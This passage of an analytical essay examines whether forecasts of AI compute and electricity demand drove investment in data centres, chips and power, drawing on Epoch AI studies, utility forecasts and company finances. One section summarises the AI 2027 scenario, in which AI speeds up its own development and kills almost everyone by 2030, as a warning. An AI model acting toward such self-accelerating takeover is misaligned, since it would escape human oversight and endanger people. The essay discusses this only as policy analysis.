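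Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Mills's calculation against measurements of equipment. Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, but an ordinary desktop computer and monitor drew 100 to 200. The researchers concluded that he had overestimated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. In a fuller study, they found that office computers and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or 3% including telephone equipment and the energy used to manufacture electronics.

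The forecast was even further off than the estimate it started from. According to the White House assessment, data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, 24 years after the forecast. Mills had also expected total US electricity demand to climb steeply, but it grew by less than 1% a year over roughly the two decades after his forecast.

Koomey later traced how the inflated numbers spread through newspapers, investment research and testimony to Congress. It is harder to show that they led companies to build power stations. American companies added roughly 200 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in the early 2000s, and several of the builders went bankrupt. But gas was cheap and states were opening their electricity markets to competition, which could explain the boom without Mills's numbers.

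Mills assumed that computers drew far more power than they did. UUNET made a similar mistake in the same years when it confused capacity with traffic. Utilities risk a similar mistake today when they count a connection request as demand.

Even so, the episode is weak evidence against the current forecasts. Berkeley Lab refuted Mills with measurements, but its later measurements show data centres' share of US electricity more than doubling between 2018 and 2023. In the 2010s, companies held consumption down by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to large, well-run data centres. They can't repeat much of that saving, because reducing the PUE from 1.2 to the theoretical minimum of 1.0 would save only 17%. Mills now heads the National Center for Energy Analytics, whose *The Rise of AI* forecasts that AI will require 75–100 gigawatts of new generation by 2030, mostly from natural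 gas. Other forecasters' estimates are close to his this time.

### Building before the demand is certain

The argument for building early is that grids grow slowly, so a utility that waits until a data centre is under construction will supply its power years late. Developers can build a large data centre in 18–24 months, but the White House assessment found that power projects completed in 2023 had taken a median of five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, according to Anthropic, and Lehane cites one line in the Midwest that took 13.

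Spare transmission lines can also serve other customers. The White House assessment's forecast of national electricity demand attributes about a third of the growth over ten years to data centres, and the rest to new factories and electric vehicles. If demand from AI fell short, a line between two cities would still be useful, much as the surplus fibre from the telecom boom was to its later owners.

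A substation beside an abandoned site might be useful to nobody, and a gas plant costs money to keep even when it stands idle. The people who would pay for surplus capacity are also different from those who make the forecasts. Level 3's shareholders chose to bet on internet traffic, but a household in Ohio can't choose another grid. Chips last perhaps five years and power stations 30 or more, so a utility that builds a plant for an AI company is betting that the company will buy several more generations of chips.

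Flexible connections could avoid some of the dilemma. Grids are built for a few hours of extreme demand and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US could connect 76 gigawatts of new load to existing power systems if those customers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25% at the busiest times, the equivalent of shutting down for about 22 hours. That is more than Anthropic's 50 gigawatts, but the capacity might not be where companies want to build, and local lines might still need upgrading. Lehane wrote that OpenAI's data centres can reduce their demand this way.

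Building ahead of demand is therefore easiest to defend for shared transmission lines and for plants that a developer has contracted to pay for. The weakest case is a power station that a utility builds at its customers' expense in response to requests that cost almost nothing to file. The technology companies' 2026 pledges to pay for their own data centres help less with this problem than they seem to, because they don't cover data centres that other developers announce and never build.

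## Compute forecasts from research groups

Most of the forecasters discussed so far wanted capital, customers or permits. Some of the numbers they used came from research groups, especially Epoch AI, that neither build data centres nor invest in them. If disinterested researchers also predicted fast growth, the forecasts were probably more than sales talk.

The researchers have commercial interests, though. Epoch sells commissioned research and advice. It advertises this service alongside its growth rates in *Trends in AI* (2026), where it says leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch wrote to test AI models, but Epoch did not disclose the funding until weeks after it announced the test. In April 2025 three former Epoch researchers announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Its backers included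 Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison, who had also invested in Aschenbrenner's fund.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, runs entirely on donations and grants, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *AI Futures Project*. An alarming forecast may attract donors, but the project wants AI companies to slow down and has no obvious stake in a building boom.

### Whether scaling can continue to 2030

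Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 gigawatts, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
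| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent in images and sound) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Unavoidable delays in each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency matters because a calculation has to pass through a model's layers in order. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond some point this stops helping much.

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible. That is 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

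Epoch estimated the run's power needs by starting from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would double that gain, and the run would last three times as long. Power would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

Epoch then assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI, of which the best-supplied company could devote about 8 to a single run. This is enough, but the margin depends heavily on the growth rate, and Epoch considered anything from 10% to 30% achievable. At 10%, the same calculation leaves about 11 gigawatts for all AI, and at 30% it leaves over 130.

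These growth rates came largely from utilities, banks and analysts predicting how much power data centres would use. The grid may be able to supply more than that, so Epoch called its estimate arguably conservative. When developers file speculative requests and a utility raises its load forecast, Epoch's method makes more growth look feasible, so anyone who uses the feasibility study to check demand forecasts is partly checking those forecasts against themselves. In 2025, Epoch and EPRI expected AI in the US to need over 50 gigawatts by 2030, while the earlier study had found room for only 30.

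Epoch AI didn't try to settle whether anybody would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, predicted that exponential growth would likely continue to 2030, but listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not. The prediction therefore depends partly on the optimism of investors, some of whom may read Epoch's reports.

### Longer waits between investments

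In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and a colleague argued that growth in AI companies' compute would soon slow because the returns are too uncertain for investors to commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. Investors would instead pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what the new models earn, and then decide on the next one. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, supported Edelman's early work on the question.

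Each round of expansion takes longer than the one before. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year, and a new data centre takes one to two years. At $300 billion, chipmakers would have to build new factories, which takes four to five years. Compute grows 3.2-fold a year if a tenfold increase takes two years, but only 1.8-fold a year if it takes four.

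Edelman's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's compute put a trillion-dollar cluster at around 2030, and accounting for the longer waits moved the date to about 2035. The essay gives the added wait as eight months at one point, so the estimate is rough.

A year later, the slowdown had not appeared where Edelman expected it. The essay assumed that OpenAI's spending on compute grew 2.2-fold a year, but the November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

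The companies ordered each expansion before seeing the returns from the previous one. Edelman had acknowledged that the argument would weaken if investors found another way to judge returns, and a published forecast may be one.

The other growth rates that Epoch publishes are harder to reconcile with one another:

| What Epoch measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
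| Cost of training | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.5-fold |

Growth in sales of new computing power has slowed a great deal since 2023, when sales rose about sixfold. It may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that the signs of this aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

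Training compute can't grow twice as fast as chip sales forever. Part of the difference comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Runs have been lengthening 1.4-fold a year, so if they stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold.

Growth may also have paused recently, despite the fivefold annual average. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that nobody had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Companies now disclose so little about training that a larger run could have gone unnoticed. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would take a 400-fold increase, or a little under four years at fivefold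 annual growth.

Leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can't grow much faster than the total supply. Fourfold annual growth would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion, nearly 8% of today's world output. According to this analysis, spending on that scale is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

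### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

*GATE* (2025), by Epoch and co-authors, is an economic model in which AI could make the economy grow that fast. It calculates how much an economy should invest, given the expected return, instead of assuming that somebody will pay for more compute.

The model has an imaginary planner who runs the whole economy and splits its output between consumption and investment. Investment in AI pays for chips, factories, data centres and research. These determine "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. The planner divides effective compute between training models and running them, which determines what share of the world's tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. Automation raises output, and the planner can invest some of the increase in AI.

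The planner chooses the path that gives people the most consumption over time, with future consumption weighted less than present consumption. If another trillion dollars of chips would eventually add more to consumption than they cost today, the planner buys them. The model also makes very rapid expansion expensive and includes limits such as energy.

According to Edelman's essay, GATE's recommended immediate investment in AI is $25 trillion. That is over a fifth of world output and more than 30 times Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI capital spending in 2026. The essay calls the result dubious, although Epoch built the model.

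The figure is enormous partly because the basic version assumes a planner who knows how much compute it takes to automate each task and counts every benefit to society as a return. A real investor has to guess how much compute is needed and will lose much of the gain to competitors and customers. In an optional setting, the planner is uncertain about automation and updates its beliefs as results come in. Epoch expected this to produce more moderate investment.

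Publishing such a model could change the beliefs it uses as inputs. Suppose $2 trillion of compute will be worth $10 trillion if it can automate a tenth of the world's work, and nothing otherwise. Investors who put the chance at 10% expect to get $1 trillion back, so they don't invest. If a published forecast persuades them that the chance is 25%, they expect $2.5 trillion and invest. The compute then exists partly because of the forecast. But the forecast hasn't changed how much compute the work requires, so the investors may still lose everything.

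GATE leaves out the effect of forecasts on investment, since its simulated planner learns from results rather than forecasts. A user could still run the model once with confident investors and once with doubtful ones, then compare the spending. The difference would give a rough idea of how strongly forecasts affect spending, if the user also knew how much forecasts had shaped investors' confidence.

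There is no sign that anybody acted on the $25 trillion figure. Investors and chipmakers had already reacted with disbelief in early 2024, when Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

### Google DeepMind's planning premise

A forecast can also change how people prepare for AI without raising money for compute. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. They are very uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible, so they want "anytime" safety measures that developers could apply quickly to today's training methods.

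Some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but DeepMind doubts that they would be ready in time. If powerful AI does not arrive until 2045, planning for the early date will have drawn effort away from research that had time to succeed.

Shah and colleagues also draw on economic growth models to argue that automated research could speed up AI development, in a loop much like GATE's. They assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly while inputs such as compute grow gradually, so DeepMind can prepare for the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems until later. Compute forecasts help estimate how much time it has to prepare. A tenfold increase takes about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year, and 30 months if it grows 2.5-fold.

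### AI 2027 as a warning

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this story, AI automates coding in early 2027, speeds up its own development, and by December is far better than the best humans at every mental task. China steals the leading American model, and fear of losing the race makes it hard to slow down. In the ending that the authors considered more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

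By the time *AI 2027* was published, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved from 2027 to 2028, but the authors kept the earlier date, partly because rewriting the story would have been a lot of work. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

The compute forecast behind the story was much less dramatic. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected AI chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold, which together would multiply the world's stock of compute by about 2.25 a year. The stock would be ten times as large in December 2027 as in March 2025. The leading company would also quadruple its share, giving it 40 times as much compute.

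| | *AI 2027* | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | About 20 million sold, perhaps 16 million in operation (Epoch AI) |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (Lifland and Kokotajlo) |
| AI spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $765 billion (Goldman Sachs) |
| AI spending in 2027 | $1 trillion | $1.09 trillion, all capex of five firms (Wachter and Wachter) |

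These forecasts were good, but that doesn't show that *AI 2027* influenced anyone's spending, because Dean used the 2025 budgets that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had already announced, along with the expansion plans of TSMC and SK Hynix. He also took his figure for improvement in chip efficiency from Epoch, so his forecast and Epoch's aren't fully independent.

The scenario attracted attention quickly. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times that May, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The following week, Vice-President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario and was worried. Asked whether the US could pause if AI was getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include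 disaster management.

### The November 2026 revision

AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

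In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They use the term roughly to mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

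The main reason was that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Even in their fastest model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

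The estimate is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Several simpler extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but one relied on Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research done by AI. Other measures had been running behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

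Compute played little part in these revisions. Lifland and Kokotajlo had found it mostly on pace in February. Their dates for automated research moved by years because they were changing their minds about what AI could do with the compute.

### Whether the warning worked

*AI 2027* was meant to be a self-defeating forecast, one that makes its own outcome less likely. It is too early to say whether it will help prevent the catastrophe that occurs in its story in 2030. It has not held back the growth of compute, since spending has been ahead of Dean's forecast.

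In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the response to AI 2027 was about as large as his 90th-percentile expectation. He thought the scenario had moved many readers towards believing that AI could advance quickly, and had given people entering AI safety a clearer idea of the threat. He was disappointed that few people had written good alternative scenarios. The benefits he described are an author's own assessment, and they don't include a slowdown.

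The warning could also have added to the race, because a government that believes its forecast of powerful AI but not its forecast of disaster has a reason to build faster. Vance's answer shows that even an official who fears the technology may refuse to stop before a rival does.

The clearest documented example is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws heavily on Dean's projections and argues that a continent with a meaningful share of the world's AI compute would be harder to cut off from AI. Dean's projections were part of *AI 2027*'s warning about a race, but the European paper uses them to argue for owning more of the equipment. Nobody has shown that the paper led to any construction, and Europe had other reasons to want its own data centres.

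By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues were calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They thought faster research at Anthropic made a pause more urgent, but it also gave investors a reason to buy the company's shares, which went on sale later that month.

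## How much of the spending the forecasts caused

All seven cases include a forecast of rapid growth, but the evidence that the forecast led to spending is much stronger in some cases than in others.

| Case | Who forecast | What they stood to gain | Who acted | Best evidence of a link | What belief could not supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Moore, then Intel and the US chip consortium | Chip sales, and suppliers ready on time | Intel and equipment makers | Intel's investment rules; the 1994 and 1997 roadmaps | Small transistors that didn't leak current |
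| Internet traffic | UUNET and WorldCom | Customers and a higher share price | Fibre companies and their lenders | AT&T's chief executive on laying cable to meet the claim | Users with fast connections |
| First AI billions | Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Money for compute | Microsoft, then Amazon and Google | The founders' emails; Anthropic's 2023 deck | Products that people would pay for |
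| Situational Awareness | Aschenbrenner | Fees and investment gains | The fund's 93 investors | Duncan's account of why he invested | Profits above what share prices already assumed |
| Data-centre boom | OpenAI, Oracle and Anthropic | Capital and higher share prices | Cloud companies, chipmakers, bondholders | Oracle's backlog and bond sale; Anthropic's prospectus | Customers for all the promised capacity |
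| Power and permits | AI companies, RAND and utilities | Permits, connections, returns on grid investment | Two administrations, utilities, PJM | The White House assessment; PJM's auction | Turbines, power lines and local consent |
| Research groups | Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project | Grants, commissions and influence | Other forecasters and some officials | The European paper that reused Dean's projections | Returns high enough to justify the spending |

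The link between forecasts and spending is strongest where a rule required someone to use the forecast. Intel's managers had to fit their proposals to the roadmap, and PJM's auction used a load forecast to set a price, whether or not anybody believed the forecast. Investors and officials could ignore the forecasts they read, and they mostly gave other reasons for acting. Famous forecasts are also a biased sample, because a forecast that influenced nobody is unlikely to become famous.

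Since 2023, companies have had at least four reasons to spend on AI. They believed that more compute would keep paying off, they had paying customers, they feared their rivals, and they could get the money.

### Revenue already earned

OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to capefearadvisors. For 2026 it expects $35 billion of revenue and $45 billion of cash burn, which together imply about $80 billion of spending (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

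Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a draft prospectus described in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026) and $17 billion in the third quarter.

| | Revenue | Costs | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
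| OpenAI, 2026 (company forecast) | $35 billion | About $80 billion | 44% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.3 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure for 2026 is cash spending, while the others are accounting costs. The companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes everything it sells through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Still, Anthropic's customers now pay for nearly all of its current operations, up from far less a year earlier, while OpenAI still needs investors to fund more than half of its spending.

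The cloud businesses are much larger. Amazon's had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025 and Google's about $59 billion, while Microsoft's Azure passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to over $30 billion, and Azure's grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). These figures include ordinary storage and databases, so they overstate demand for AI.

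Some of the cloud companies' AI revenue also came originally from investors. Payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025, and were more than OpenAI received from all its customers.

Revenue is easier to compare with the cost of building when that cost is spread over the life of the assets. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and 35% into data centres, which last seven to 40. If the whole industry divides its spending that way and data centres last 20 years, the $765 billion of AI capital spending that Goldman Sachs estimates for 2026 will cost about $96 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. OpenAI and Anthropic together should have revenue of at least $85 billion in 2026, even if Anthropic's stops growing. The equipment also benefits other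 users, such as Google's search engine and Meta's advertising business. Existing demand could therefore plausibly support a large part of what companies bought in 2026, but they plan to buy more in 2027 and must still recover the cost of earlier years' purchases.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could pay for most of this spending themselves. By Fitzgerald's count, they had $62 billion of free cash flow in the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. But their cash came largely from advertising, shopping and office software, so it explains how they could afford data centres but not why they chose to build them. Meta has no cloud business comparable to its competitors', but is also spending heavily on data centres. It told investors that its Muse AI models will become profitable once they cost less than a tenth as much to run and their revenue has grown. AI already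 helps Meta to sell advertising, but the company is also betting on a forecast that running costs will fall tenfold.

Revenue might also be less durable than it looks. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. One consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's Claude in a month.

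### Fear of falling behind

Executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", partly because Alphabet could find other uses for spare capacity. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was riskier. He argued that if a company planned for superintelligence in five years and it arrived in three, the company would be out of position for what he considered the most important technology in history.

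A forecast can change a company's decision to build without convincing anyone that it is probably right, if building too little would lose the company much more than building too much. Suppose a company is considering an extra $100 billion of data centres. If it builds them and scale turns out not to matter, it loses $60 billion and finds other uses for the rest. If it doesn't build them and scale does matter, it loses $600 billion of its market to a rival. Building is the better bet as long as the chance that scale matters is above about 9%, so a forecast that raises an executive's estimate of that chance from 5% to 15% is enough to justify building.

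The same calculation shows that rivalry increases spending only when executives have at least some belief that scale matters. An executive who is sure it doesn't has no reason to match competitors' spending. Kevin Scott's 2019 email about Google's lead worried Microsoft's leaders because they thought larger models would keep getting more useful.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. The description can persuade companies and governments that others are racing, so they hurry too, with less time for safety and less willingness to cooperate. Suppose two companies each want to match whatever the other builds. Both will build 2 gigawatts if each expects the other to build 2, but 10 if a published forecast convinces them to expect 10. Either expectation comes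 true, and each company can point to what the other built as proof that it had no choice.

This fits the way AI companies have raised money and lobbied governments. Anthropic warned investors in 2023 that the leading companies would soon be too far ahead for others to catch up, and OpenAI compared American and Chinese power stations when it asked for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The evidence that such statements created the rivalry is weaker. Google and Microsoft had competed for two decades before either built a large language model, and the US government was restricting China's access to advanced chips by 2022.

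Fear of rivals doesn't explain every decision. From January 2025, Microsoft had the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, but it let Oracle take a contract worth about $300 billion. If Microsoft had been driven only by fear, it would have kept that business from Oracle.

### Cheap or abundant capital

Borrowing was expensive when the boom began, because the US Federal Reserve held its main interest rate above 5% from May 2023 to September 2024, the highest level in more than 20 years. The big technology companies didn't need to borrow much at first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX sold only $17 billion of bonds in 2024, according to 赵颖's report *AI债务泡沫要破了？高盛首次公开承认* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. They sold $108 billion in 2025 and $244 billion in roughly the first half of 2026.

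Easy borrowing therefore helps explain how the boom got so large, but not why it started. Borrowing mattered even more to the smaller cloud companies and to OpenAI, which have no advertising business to pay for their data centres.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and greater capability may raise productivity. Expected productivity gains then attract more finance. Herrera doesn't test this framework with data, but it shows where an attempt to measure each cause would go wrong.

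OpenAI had almost no revenue when Microsoft invested in 2019. The investment paid for the computers that trained GPT-3. Later models built on GPT-3 brought in customers, and those customers are now a good reason to build data centres. Comparing companies with the same revenue would therefore underestimate the effect of belief in the forecasts, because it would leave out the earlier belief that produced the revenue.

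The four explanations also don't divide the spending into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose Oracle will build a data centre only if it expects customers and can find lenders. Losing either would stop the project, so each accounts for all of the spending on it. It is more useful to ask what would have happened if one cause had been weaker.

Statements about motives can mislead too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* attributes companies' exponentially growing investment in compute to the regular gains they had seen from scaling. This is plausible, but the paper includes it as background and doesn't test it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) more cautiously describe developers as "betting" that computing power will remain important. Developers can make that bet because they trust a scaling law, because their customers are waiting, or because a rival has already made it.

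### What happened when conditions changed

The explanations are easier to tell apart when something goes wrong, because they make different predictions.

| Explanation | If credit tightens | If a cheap rival model appears |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in compute forecasts | Companies with cash carry on, and others accept worse terms | Companies keep building unless they decide that progress needs less compute |
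| Revenue already earned | Companies carry on until their sales stall | Companies cut back if prices fall faster than use grows |
| Fear of rivals | No leader cuts alone, but once one does, others follow | Leaders spend more to regain their advantage |
| Abundant capital | The heaviest borrowers cut first, even if they have customers | Little changes unless lenders take fright |

The release of DeepSeek's cheap model in January 2025 tested the predictions in the right-hand column, and the big companies raised their spending plans afterwards. This is most expected if they were spending out of fear of rivals, though it is also consistent with their believing the compute forecasts. Revenue alone doesn't explain the first few weeks well, because nobody could yet have known whether cheaper models would bring in enough new customers to make up for lower prices. But the companies had probably set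 most of their budgets before DeepSeek's release, so only later increases, such as Meta's in April, are good evidence of how they reacted.

A slower version of this test is still running. Cheap open models often match the leading ones within a year, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Whether they eventually close the gap depends on what customers want. On any test with a maximum score, the cheap models eventually get close to it and the leaders lose their advantage. If customers value something without a ceiling, such as the length of the task an AI can finish, the leaders can stay ahead as long as they outspend everyone else. If most customers need only abilities that have a ceiling, the revenue explanation predicts that the leaders will cut spending. Executives who believe in AGI might keep spending anyway, which would be unusually clear evidence that belief affects spending.

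Credit tightened in the autumn of 2026. Worldwide sales of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Michael Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). The Chinese financial site JRJ reported that by late October the cost of insuring Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle debt against default had reached levels more typical of risky borrowers.

The four largest spenders barely changed their combined guidance for the year between July and October. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said Amazon could fund its plan. The heavily indebted neoclouds fared much worse, so access to capital seems to matter a great deal to weak borrowers but, so far, very little to strong ones.

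Even some weak borrowers kept going. No major data-centre deal had collapsed when 董静 reported for Wallstreetcn, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, that borrowing had become harder. The fund manager Connor Minnaar said many companies were racing to open as much capacity as possible and cared less about borrowing costs. Either rivalry or unmet demand could explain this.

OpenAI is a better test of the revenue explanation, because its growth has paused. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). It is also struggling to finish a funding round that it has scaled back to $20 billion. Yet OpenAI expects revenue to triple in 2027 and plans to burn another $40 billion. If existing sales determined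 its spending, it should be planning to slow down. It seems to be relying on a forecast instead, although two flat months are too few to show that the forecast is wrong.

All these tests cover short periods compared with the time construction takes. Companies order chips and power a year or more ahead, so spending in October 2026 mostly reflects decisions made before credit tightened. If the big companies still raise their budgets in 2027 after a year of expensive borrowing, abundant capital will look much less important to their spending.

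### Without the essay

Investors might have found the opportunity without Aschenbrenner's essay or any other. Nvidia published its sales every quarter, ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its release, and chipmakers made their own growth forecasts.

The biggest spenders had better information than any essayist because they could see their own customers' orders. This is a good reason to doubt that a single author caused the boom.

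The reply is a much weaker argument against the influence of forecasts as a group. Removing one essay has little effect when readers still have the others, even if removing all of them would have a large effect. Without the forecasts, investors who would have acted eventually might also have acted later. With spending doubling every year, a one-month delay in the whole build-out would have lowered 2026 spending by about 6%, or $43 billion on Goldman Sachs's figure, and a six-month delay would have lowered it by 29%, or $224 billion. Forecasts could therefore have caused a lot of 2026's spending just by bringing it forward, even if that spending would eventually have happened without them.

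### Founding investments, later spending and public policy

Belief probably mattered most to the founding investments. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2021 had little or no revenue, and no bank would have lent them what they needed, so somebody had to believe in scale before they could buy large amounts of compute. Neither company, very likely, would have grown as it did without its founders' conviction. The published compute forecasts probably had little effect, since Microsoft's executives wrote about Google's lead and not about OpenAI's growth curve. Google would have kept building large models anyway.

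The forecasts' effect on later capital spending differed by company. Demand from customers and competition with rivals probably explain most of what Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent up to 2025, though published forecasts may have brought some of it forward by weeks or a few months. This is a guess, since no company has released the budget papers that could confirm it. The forecasts have had more influence on commitments for 2027 and beyond, because nobody has yet earned the revenue to pay for those commitments. Forecasts matter most at OpenAI, Oracle and the neoclouds, which have to persuade outsiders that the customers will come.

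Forecasts gave officials numbers and a sense of urgency, but rivalry with China would probably have led Washington to issue similar federal orders without them. The clearest case since 2023 of a forecast causing spending comes from utilities. PJM's customers are already paying for data centres that existed only in its forecast, even though they never chose to rely on it.

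## What a fulfilled forecast is worth as evidence of AI progress

If forecasts caused some of the spending on AI compute, the spending is weaker evidence that the forecasters understood AI. How much weaker depends on what they got right. The usual story about compute combines four claims: spending on AI will grow, compute will grow with it, models will become more capable as compute grows, and they will reach a certain level by a certain date. Belief in the story can greatly raise spending, but it can't change how much a bigger model can do.

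| Claim | What belief can do | What belief can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Spending will grow | Persuade investors and lenders to pay | Keep them paying forever without returns |
| Compute will grow | Pay for chips, buildings and power | Make turbines and power lines arrive at once |
| Capability will follow compute | Pay for bigger models, which test the claim | Change how much a bigger model can do |
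| It will happen by a given date | Bring purchases and research forward | Guarantee that the research succeeds |

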